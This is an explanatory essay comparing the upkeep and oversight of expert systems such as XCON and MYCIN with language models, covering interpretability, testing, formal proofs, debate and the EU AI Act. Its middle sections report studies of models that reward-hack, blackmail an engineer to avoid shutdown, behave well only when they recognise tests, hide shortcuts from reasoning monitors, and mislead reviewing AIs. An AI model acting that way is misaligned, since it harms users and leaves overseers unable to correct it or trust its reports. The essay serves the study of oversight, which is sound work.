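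The study found four malfunctions in 8,300 months of alert activity, which suggests a rough rate of just over one a year for a hospital with 200 alerts. If all nine unexplained cases were malfunctions too, the rate would be nearly four a year. Even that is probably too low, because the method detects only changes in how often an alert fires. It would probably miss a rule that was wrong from its first day, and more than half of the malfunctions in Wright and colleagues' collection were of that kind.

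Software can do some of this searching. In one of the 68 cases, an outside service for judging whether a scan was appropriate stopped sending results. For four days doctors saw no alerts, and nobody complained. An automatic monitor caught the fault because daily alerts had dropped from more than 1,000 to none. In Oregon, standard statistical tests flagged 18 of the 19 suspicious alerts they could be applied to, but they also flagged 44 that the expert had considered normal. The tests would not work on about a third of the alerts, which had no stable pattern to compare against.

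Recent work suggests that the underlying problems persist. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose from how rules handled the route by which a patient takes a drug. Some produced false alerts and others suppressed necessary ones.

Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 alerts that interrupt staff at work at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of the times staff dismissed an alert without acting on it. One, which warned that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection, became much more frequent in April 2023. A panel of more than 30 specialists was unfamiliar with it, and technical staff found no error in its logic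 and no recent change to it. But the clinic's policy had changed around that time, and no longer required everyone to wear masks against COVID-19.

The Mayo team's method starts from alerts that staff see and dismiss, so it can't find an alert that has stopped appearing. Much current work also focuses on the alerts staff see, because staff who see too many pay less attention to each. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, lists machine-learning programs among the proposed remedies. These programs learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and hide some of them accordingly. So far, studies have shown them to be feasible only at single sites. If they spread, hospitals will need a record of what the programs hide. Otherwise, when an expected reminder doesn't appear, staff won't easily be able to tell whether a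 program hid it or the rule is broken.

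## How far does the comparison with machine-learned AI hold?

If a hospital uses machine learning to decide which alerts to hide, its staff can't look up the rule that hid a particular alert, because nobody wrote one. A machine-learned system gets its behaviour from training on data. In a language model such as Anthropic's Claude, training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the output comes close to what the developers want. The weights together determine every answer, and usually no single weight stands for a fact or a step in a procedure.

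| Point of comparison | Hand-written rules | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What people can read | Every rule, though often not the reason for it | Weights, which mean little by themselves |
| How people change the system | They edit a rule, and the others keep their wording | They retrain it, which can alter many weights at once |
| Range of tasks | One narrow task | Almost anything a user can describe |
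| Behaviour in tests | The same as in use | Possibly different, if the model detects the test |
| Reach of a small change | Distant effects, through shared facts | Distant effects, through shared weights |
| Reasons behind the desired behaviour | Often missing from the rules | Often missing from the training examples |
| Explanations | A record of the rules the program used | Text the model writes, which can leave things out |

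The first four rows mostly show differences, and the next two show similarities. Explanations look alike in the two kinds of system but are produced differently. Most of the differences make language models harder to oversee than XCON was.

### Weights instead of rules

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the weights do. Smith reports in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent 2025 moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards more practical problems. Anthropic's team has made a similar move. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim at fully understanding how neural networks work and now favours research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Both teams can learn useful things about a model, but neither can give a maintainer anything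 like a listing of XCON's rules.

Clancey could read all of MYCIN's rules without seeing the program's plan, so translating a model's weights into readable statements might solve only part of the problem, especially if there were millions of statements.

Language models are easier to test on many cases than R1 was. Checking R1 took six experts about an hour for each order. A developer can run a language model on thousands of cases overnight and have another model grade the answers, though the grades may be wrong.

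Expert systems and machine-learned systems also differ in how a change affects parts nobody meant to change. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described this problem in machine-learning software at Google, which they called entanglement and summed up as "changing anything changes everything".

A small invented example shows how this works. An ice-cream seller predicts sales from two thermometers, A and B, which have small errors of the same size. Each extra degree brings about 10 more sales, so training gives each thermometer a weight of roughly 5:

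extra sales = 5 × A + 5 × B

A and B are the two readings, in degrees above average. The seller then replaces thermometer A with a perfect one and retrains the system. The best weights are now 10 for A and 0 for B. Thermometer B hasn't changed, but its reading no longer affects the prediction, so it can't limit the error if A breaks.

Retraining avoids one problem that rules with certainty factors had. Adding rules about earthquakes left the number on Mr Holmes's burglary rule too high. Training on cases that included earthquakes would have adjusted the numbers for burglary and earthquakes together. But retraining can also change numbers that were fine, and nobody reviews a model's billions of numbers individually.

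### Narrow training with wide effects

Language models can show entanglement in a more alarming form. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying insecure code without warning the user. The retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions unrelated to code about 20 per cent of the time, sometimes saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans.

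In a second version of the training data, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Training on those examples did not have this effect, although the code was equally insecure. The effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant, such as a willingness to harm the people it works for.

A model trained to cheat on some tasks can also start cheating on others. This kind of cheating, called reward hacking, means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, training on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating from 28 to 78 per cent on tasks where it did serious harm. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the model may partly have been repeating a trick it had just practised.

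That explanation doesn't work as well for an experiment by researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic had used to train real models. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to sabotage the research project's code. Further training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools.

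In the disk cabinet example, a maintainer could have found the connection between the rules by listing the facts they shared. Developers of language models have no comparable list of the behaviours that a new set of examples might affect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and notes that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion. Developers can often explain a side effect after seeing it, but predicting the next one is much harder.

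### Teaching a model the reasons

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow set of examples, perhaps good behaviour can too. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, a document that sets out how the model should act. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the earlier version focused on explicit principles and guardrails rather than judgement about the situation. In January 2026 Anthropic replaced this list of standalone principles with a document that explains the reasons for them, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes matters.

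According to its announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic uses the constitution to ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development, because a present-day model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

MYCIN's rule against giving tetracycline to young children was stated without a reason, so a reader couldn't tell when to make an exception. The constitution describes a further risk for language models. If developers train a model always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this does the person no good, the model might learn that it is the kind of system that protects itself before it helps people, and behave accordingly in unrelated conversations. MYCIN's rule applied only to tetracycline however badly people understood it, whereas a language model can generalise from an unexplained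 rule as though it had some other reason behind it. The examples of insecure code suggest how far that can go.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether it helps to teach a model reasons. Anthropic had found that, in fictional dilemmas, models sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of chats in which it used no tools. The researchers concluded that the model had not learned how to act when it worked on its own, and that it relied instead on what it had absorbed from stories about AI.

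Researchers retrained Claude Sonnet 4, by then an old model, on different sets of examples and measured how often it misbehaved in three dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts of text are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Additional training data | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
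| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI in similar dilemmas behaves well and discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma, and the AI gives careful advice | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

To get examples with reasons, the researchers gave the model instructions such as to be open about its uncertainty and to work within accepted rules. They removed these instructions before training on the answers. For the advice examples, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, so conversations about ethics alone were not enough.

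The two kinds of training are best compared on tests unlike the training data. Training directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate, broader audits. Training on the advice examples did better in those audits, even though the user, not the AI, faced the dilemma in these examples. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training risky because it can stop a test from detecting a problem without removing much of the problem.

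In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later training.

These results support giving reasons, but they don't isolate the effect of doing so, because rewriting an answer to fit the constitution can improve it in other ways too. The researchers also tried many versions of the data, which probably makes the best one look slightly better than it is. The broader audits partly address that problem, though the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour that none of their tests would detect.

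OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from training models on documents about aligned or misaligned AI before the later stages of training. The effects tended to disappear once the models had learned to reason at length. In realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. OpenAI used different documents and a different model, so this doesn't refute Anthropic's findings, but it shows that the effects of such training can fail to carry over.

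In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's Lindsey also cautioned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A correction may therefore not spread far enough, while a fault from another part of training may spread much too far.

### Tests that a model can recognise

XCON applied the same rules to test orders and real ones, so a version that produced a correct diagram for a test order would configure an identical order correctly in the factory. The stored cases for QMR and ripple-down rules were useful for the same reason.

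A language model may behave differently in tests than in real use. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes this to the model realising when it was being tested. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the model's near-zero rate of blackmail to training on thousands of artificial dilemmas. Both accounts could be true, since that training may also have taught the model to recognise artificial dilemmas. In situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than its successors.

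A model can behave differently when tested without planning to deceive anyone. If training rewards good behaviour mainly in situations that look like tests, the model may learn to behave well only then. Whatever the cause, a model's passing a stored case may reveal little about how it will handle a real case with the same content. The comparison is weakest here, because nothing in the record of XCON or MYCIN shows how to maintain a system that responds to being tested.

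The wide range of tasks that language models perform makes testing them even harder. Internist-1's team could write a textbook case for every disease in its knowledge base, but nobody can list all the situations in which a language model might do harm. Kutasov and colleagues say they "obviously can't" train on every one.

### Rule traces and written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of trouble. This written reasoning resembles MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW, and is often much easier to follow. But MYCIN's explanations came from the same rules as its advice, so when a maintainer changed a rule, both changed. A language model produces its written reasoning the same way as its other text, so training can change what it writes about an action without stopping the action.

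Google saw this happen in a small training run that was not part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts was meant for the model's answers but accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

- Words associated with taking shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning.
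- Features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

Someone who relied on the reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about 11 of every 100 at the start and about 36 at the end. If shortcuts also became 26 per cent more common, the number missed would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46. The reasoning was still worth reading because it revealed almost two-thirds of the shortcuts. But anyone who judged the model by how often it discussed shortcuts would have thought it was improving.

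In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the case to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties may not be enough. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. MYCIN's traces omitted the reasons for its rules, but they did not become less accurate as the program improved.

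### Code whose owners don't understand it

Language models also write ordinary software, sometimes for people who never read most of it. This code is more like XCON than a model's weights are, because a programmer can inspect every line. Long before language models existed, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason why being able to inspect the code may not be enough.

Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which he called a theory. The program text and its documentation are secondary. A programmer who has the theory can do three things:

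- explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world;
- justify why each part is the way it is;
- work out how to fit a new demand into the existing design.

Naur thought nobody could write the theory down completely. To extend a program well, a programmer must see that a new demand resembles something the program already does, and Naur believed no set of rules could capture this sense of similarity.

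His main example was a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on another computer. Group B received the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's structure. Group A spotted the problems at once and found simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

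Naur described a program as alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes, and dead once that team breaks up. A dead program may still produce useful results, and its condition shows only when someone asks for a change and nobody knows how to make it well. The note "possibly wrong see ken" in the thyroid rules marks where part of a theory had stayed with one person. DEC kept XCON alive, in this sense, with a year of help from Carnegie Mellon.

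By Naur's definition, a program may be dead from the day it is delivered if an AI wrote it and its owner only described what it should do. The owner may know well what the program is for but be unable to explain why any part of it is there.

Naur's cases don't establish his stronger claim that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". They come from his own experience and that of people he knew, and they show only that experienced teams did better than newcomers. The experts at seven sites wrote similar disease profiles for QMR from articles and instructions, though recording published findings is easier than extending somebody else's design.

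*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) measured how using AI affects programmers' understanding. In the study, 52 mostly junior programmers completed a short task with a Python library that was new to them, and a randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, the group with AI averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need most for checking code they didn't write. The group with AI was not significantly faster at the task.

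People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to score better than those who had it do all the work, though they may have been more interested in learning to begin with. The study measured what people learned from one brief exercise. Owners of a large program could understand it better, since they have months to learn how it works, or worse, since there is far more to understand.

### Can AI do the maintenance?

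An owner might reply that none of this matters if an AI can maintain the code. An AI can read a large program far faster than a new employee can, answer questions about it and draft a change within minutes. It also makes Naur's preferred remedy easier to carry out. He advised owners of a dead program to discard the text and let a new team solve the problem afresh. McDermott's group needed about four person-months just to rewrite R1, and an AI might draft a similar program much faster.

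The AI would still need to know what the program is for. It could not have learned from R1's code, for example, that the factory had no use for diagrams with parts nobody had ordered. An AI that starts each session without memory of the last one also loses what it understood about the design, unless someone has stored it in notes like MYCIN's JUSTIFICATION entries.

AI can also help repair other AI systems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten kinds of fault, including deception and flattery. For each fault, the AI searched the literature, proposed a retraining method, tried it for about half an hour on one processor, and used the scores to improve it. Twenty-eight experienced researchers worked on the same faults for up to eight hours each.

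The AI's best methods did better than the researchers'. They also worked on tests the AI had not used to develop them and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not help the AI. This is good evidence that AI can already do some of the maintenance better than specialists who have a working day to do it.

Chen and colleagues chose faults that public tests already measure, which let them score each attempt automatically. Faults that nobody has noticed are harder to deal with. The fault in the Boston hospital's amiodarone alert took a day to repair, but nobody noticed it for more than three years.

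An owner could ask a second AI to look for faults and check the repairs. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that this works reasonably well in straightforward cases. In harder cases, an AI's account of its work sometimes convinced the reviewing AI that it had achieved something it had not. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer had instructions to look for exactly that kind of cheating. When an AI started the reviewers itself, its instructions sometimes made them much less critical.

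DEC's former technical editors could recognise a bad configuration whatever the program reported. The owner of AI-written code similarly needs someone who understands the task well enough to recognise bad code and disagree with both AIs.

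## How can people oversee a system they do not fully understand?

DEC's former technical editors could reject a bad configuration without knowing which of XCON's several thousand rules had produced it. People who oversee AI often have to work the same way. They can test what a system produces, prove that it has some property, study its internals, get help from other AI systems, or limit what it can do and organise the people responsible for it.

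### Testing outputs

Testing shows how well a system does on the cases people try. DEC's 50 test orders and Internist-1's textbook cases let people test the programs without knowing how they worked, as long as someone could recognise a wrong answer.

Even a perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. If a system fails on a proportion p of real cases, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include no failure is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. So if R1 had configured all 50 orders correctly, DEC could have been 95 per cent confident only that R1 would fail on less than about 6 per cent of orders. Testing 10,000 cases without a failure lowers the limit to about 0.03 per cent, which still allows about 300 failures in a service that handles a million requests a day.

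The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. That is realistic for crashes, which software can detect automatically, but less realistic for logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unstated rule about how it should behave. For example, an online shop might accept the same voucher twice without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best.

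People may not be able to review AI's findings as fast as AI produces them. In about six months, Anthropic's models found more than 29,000 possible security flaws in important software. People had reviewed only about 6,000 of them, or a fifth, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Security flaws are fairly well defined, and checking one takes much less work than judging whether a long research report is sound or whether a year of medical advice helped patients.

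Tests are also less informative about a model that suspects it is being tested, because it may behave differently in real use.

### Proving that a program has a property

A formal proof can show that a program has a given property for every possible input, not just a sample. Someone states the property in mathematical language, and a computer checks each step of the proof. The nearest equivalent for expert systems was the automatic checker, which could find contradictory rules but not false ones.

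Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. Experts spent years working out what it was supposed to do before they could prove that it did.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project that used AI for the laborious part of formal verification. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a formal methods company, on 123 open-source libraries. Google's OSS-Fuzz project already tested these libraries by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Fuzzing can't try every input, since there are 2^800 possible inputs of just 100 bytes.

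The project turned the existing tests into proofs:

1. Software converted each fuzzing test into a formal statement of what the program must do.
2. Claude wrote a proof that the compiled program meets this statement for every input under 64 MB.
3. Rocq, a proof checker, verified the proof.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude's proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs cover 239 starting points for tests. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 per instruction.

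OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was in libexpat, a widely used XML parser, where certain inputs could make the program write past the end of its allocated memory.

The proofs do not show that the libraries work as intended. An image library that turned every picture into a blank square would pass, provided it exited normally. The proofs also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, in a simplified model of the machine and the Linux operating system. Most laptops and phones use other processors, which require different compiled code.

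Proving more requires a precise statement of what the program should do. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its data format. This was possible because the standard already existed. Most software has no such standard, and if an AI writes the statement itself, it can make mistakes that nobody notices.

Tolmach and Klaus show how a formal translation can pass a computer's check without meaning the same as the original. An AI system had to translate a deliberately false step into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The system added the assumption that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. In another study they cite, a computer accepted 89.5 per cent of an AI agent's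 formal statements, but only 60.5 per cent meant the same as the original. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have a reason to stress the part that still needs experts, but their examples are easy to check.

Well-chosen properties could have caught the faults in the Boston hospital's alerts. Suppose the hospital had required a proof, after every edit, that each alert would appear for at least one possible patient. The lead-test alert would have failed this check as soon as someone added the two blank conditions. The amiodarone alert would have passed, because it still worked for patients with the old drug code. To catch its fault, somebody would have had to state that the rule must recognise every code in current use for the drug.

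Formal proof is harder to apply to language models. Developers can prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that blocks a payment above a set limit. But a proof checker needs a mathematical definition of the property being proved, and developers have no agreed one for an honest answer or good advice.

### Studying the internals

If nobody can state the property, researchers can look inside the model for signs of trouble. One common method is to compare the model's internal activity on two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and look for a pattern that distinguishes them. Researchers then train a small program called a probe to measure how strongly the pattern is present in new cases. They can also strengthen or suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. If it does, the pattern probably helps cause the behaviour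 rather than just accompanying it.

Anthropic's interpretability team used this approach on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose perfect score on tests of misbehaviour had looked too good. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the work as an influential case study. The team found internal patterns linked to the model recognising that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This was good evidence that the score had depended partly on recognising the tests, which nobody could have established from the score alone. The team still could not tell how often the model would misbehave in real use, since suppressing a pattern can disturb other things too.

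Developers can also run a probe on a model in service, but its warnings are less reliable when the problem is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. If 100 of every million answers are deceptive, it will flag 99 of them along with about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one warning in 100 will be real. The probe still reduces the number of answers people must read from a million to about 10,000, which may make review feasible.

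MYCIN could list every rule relevant to a conclusion, whereas a probe measures only the pattern it was trained to find and may fail on examples unlike those in its training. Current methods can therefore support a claim that a particular pattern is present and affects what a model does, but not that a deployed model contains nothing else of concern. Even MYCIN's complete listing couldn't rule out other problems, because the rules left out their reasons and the program's overall plan.

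### Help from other AI systems

Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods that let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. One such method is debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides who is right. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can ask it questions.

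In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know much about and, for each subject, wrote ten pairs of statements, with one true and one false statement in each pair. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant picked a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In further experiments, other AI models judged the debates.

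| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people voting after a debate, with confident judges counting for more | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant but small in absolute terms. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92, which would mean that 15 more people were right after the debate than before. That group started below 50 per cent, so part of its gain may have been a return to the average. Even after the debate, four in ten chose the wrong statement out of two. Judges who felt sure of their final answer did better, with 74 per cent right among those whose confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

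Discussing the debate in groups did not make people more accurate. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent, mainly because judges with the right answer gave in. Panels of seven judges drawn from a pool of five different models did become more accurate through discussion.

The results for AI judges are hard to compare with those for people, because most of the models could already answer most of the questions correctly. The results are still a reason not to assume that a method that helps people will help a weaker AI in the same job.

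#### Training with a critic

Debate can also provide the reward when developers train a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an experiment at Google DeepMind. The model being trained attempted difficult maths problems as "Alice" and criticised Alice's solutions as "Bob". A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25.

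Without Bob as a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge, and her rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The judge remained reliable for much longer with Bob. The best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with Bob, 72.6 per cent without him, and 77.3 per cent when the researchers rewarded Alice using the true answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without a critic and training with the true answers.

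Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points. Developers who don't know the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does little harm if training runs too long.

Debate also went wrong in early trials, because the judge favoured long texts. Bob's criticisms grew longer and longer, and he won almost every exchange. The researchers solved this by limiting him to 150 words, but the limit also keeps him from explaining a complicated error properly. They think that, without restrictions, debate training probably leads the players to fool the judge.

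#### When is a critic worth having?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a weaker judge assess a stronger model's solutions to programming and logic puzzles. The critic could agree or disagree with a proposed solution, so no model had to defend an answer it considered false. In three of five pairings of model and judge, the critic raised the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no measurable difference.

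In the successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, a critic might point to an input on which the proposed program fails, and the judge could work through that input. In the other pairings, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion without checking it. Nearly all the benefit came from a single criticism, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but both conditions are easy to test before anyone relies on a critic.

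These experiments used tasks with known answers because researchers needed the answers to score the results, but overseers will most want help on tasks without known answers. Elasky and colleagues also cite Engels and colleagues, who compared four kinds of oversight in games between stronger and weaker models. Debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in strength, but every method succeeded less often as the stronger side improved.

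Myers's seminars served a similar purpose to AI critics, which expert systems did not have. Colleagues could ask for the article behind any entry in a draft profile, so they did not have to rely only on the volunteer's confidence.

### Limits on the system and duties for its owners

An organisation can also reduce how much its overseers need to know. DEC did this by dividing XCON's rules into modules, and Compton's group did it by letting each correction affect only the cases under one rule. No one can divide a language model's weights this way, but the model's owner can limit what it may do.

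Suppose a shop lets an AI system approve refunds of up to £50, with no more than 200 a day. The manager knows that wrong refunds can't cost more than £10,000 a day, whatever goes on inside the model. The guarantee depends only on the ordinary software that enforces the limits, which a programmer can read and test. The maximum loss is much harder to calculate if the system can also change prices, write to customers and edit its own code.

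Other safeguards depend on people. The record of expert systems gives fairly direct support to three of them:

- Keep trained maintainers. DEC's first group needed about a year to take over XCON, so an owner who starts training people after the experts leave has started too late.
- Record reasons. QMR-KAT stored the articles behind each entry, whereas the thyroid rules told maintainers to "see ken".
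- Be able to stop or replace the system. Pittsburgh could write QMR around Internist-1's profiles because the team had stored the knowledge separately from the program.

A stop button is of little use if nobody can do the work once the system is off. DEC still employed people who had configured computers by hand. A company that has let those skills disappear may keep a faulty system running because it has no alternative.

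#### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law turns some of these duties into requirements. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. It says that people must be able to oversee them, in the Act's words "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

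- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

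Article 14 clearly requires that overseers be able to stop the system, and it comes close to requiring that they be able to detect errors. It doesn't require them to find the cause of an error or repair it. A physician using MYCIN could have met most of the article's requirements without being able to change a single rule safely.

The requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer. The new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, is 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. For products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I, the date is August 2028 (FPF, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The original proposal for the delay left the content of Articles 9 to 15 unchanged (Kennedys, *The 2025 European Commission EU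 digital omnibus package*).

#### Do human reviewers catch errors?

Article 14 relies on people to notice when a system goes wrong, but people often trust the system too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system, some of which were wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

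Experts may be less prone to such over-reliance when they are doing their own work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks from their own field. Many of the others paid online workers to judge unfamiliar matters, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had little reason to be careful. Experts can still be misled, though. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

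Giving reviewers useful help is also difficult, according to *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of people judging an AI system that was usually but not always right. When an AI is usually right, reviewers get little practice at spotting its errors and have many reasons to agree with it.

An organisation can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI used in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that must be shown to work, because workload, missing information or a badly placed approval step can weaken it. One way to test it is to plant mistakes. Suppose a laboratory adds 50 known mistakes to the comments a pathologist reviews, and the pathologist catches 30, or 60 per cent. If the pathologist also catches 12 real mistakes in the same period, there were probably about 20 in total, so about eight got through. This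 estimate holds only if the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the real ones. The laboratory must also remove any planted mistakes that the pathologist misses.

The reviewer's role also affects which errors they can catch. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision, people who monitor and step in when something looks wrong, and people who set goals and review overall performance. The pathologist who checked PEIRS's comments was in the first group. Approving each decision could not have revealed the missing lead-test reminders in Boston, because the system produced no reminders to approve.

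### Is understanding necessary, or are reliable checks enough?

Researchers disagree about how far checks can replace understanding. Anthropic's interpretability team, on a page that the Longterm Wiki has copied, calls it "very challenging to reason about the safety of neural networks without understanding them". The best argument for this view is that people can only test or prove what they have thought of. Someone who understands why a system works can also predict where it will fail. For example, a specialist who knew how the fungus behind one kind of meningitis spreads could suspect that disease after unusual winds, but MYCIN's rules gave it no way to do so.

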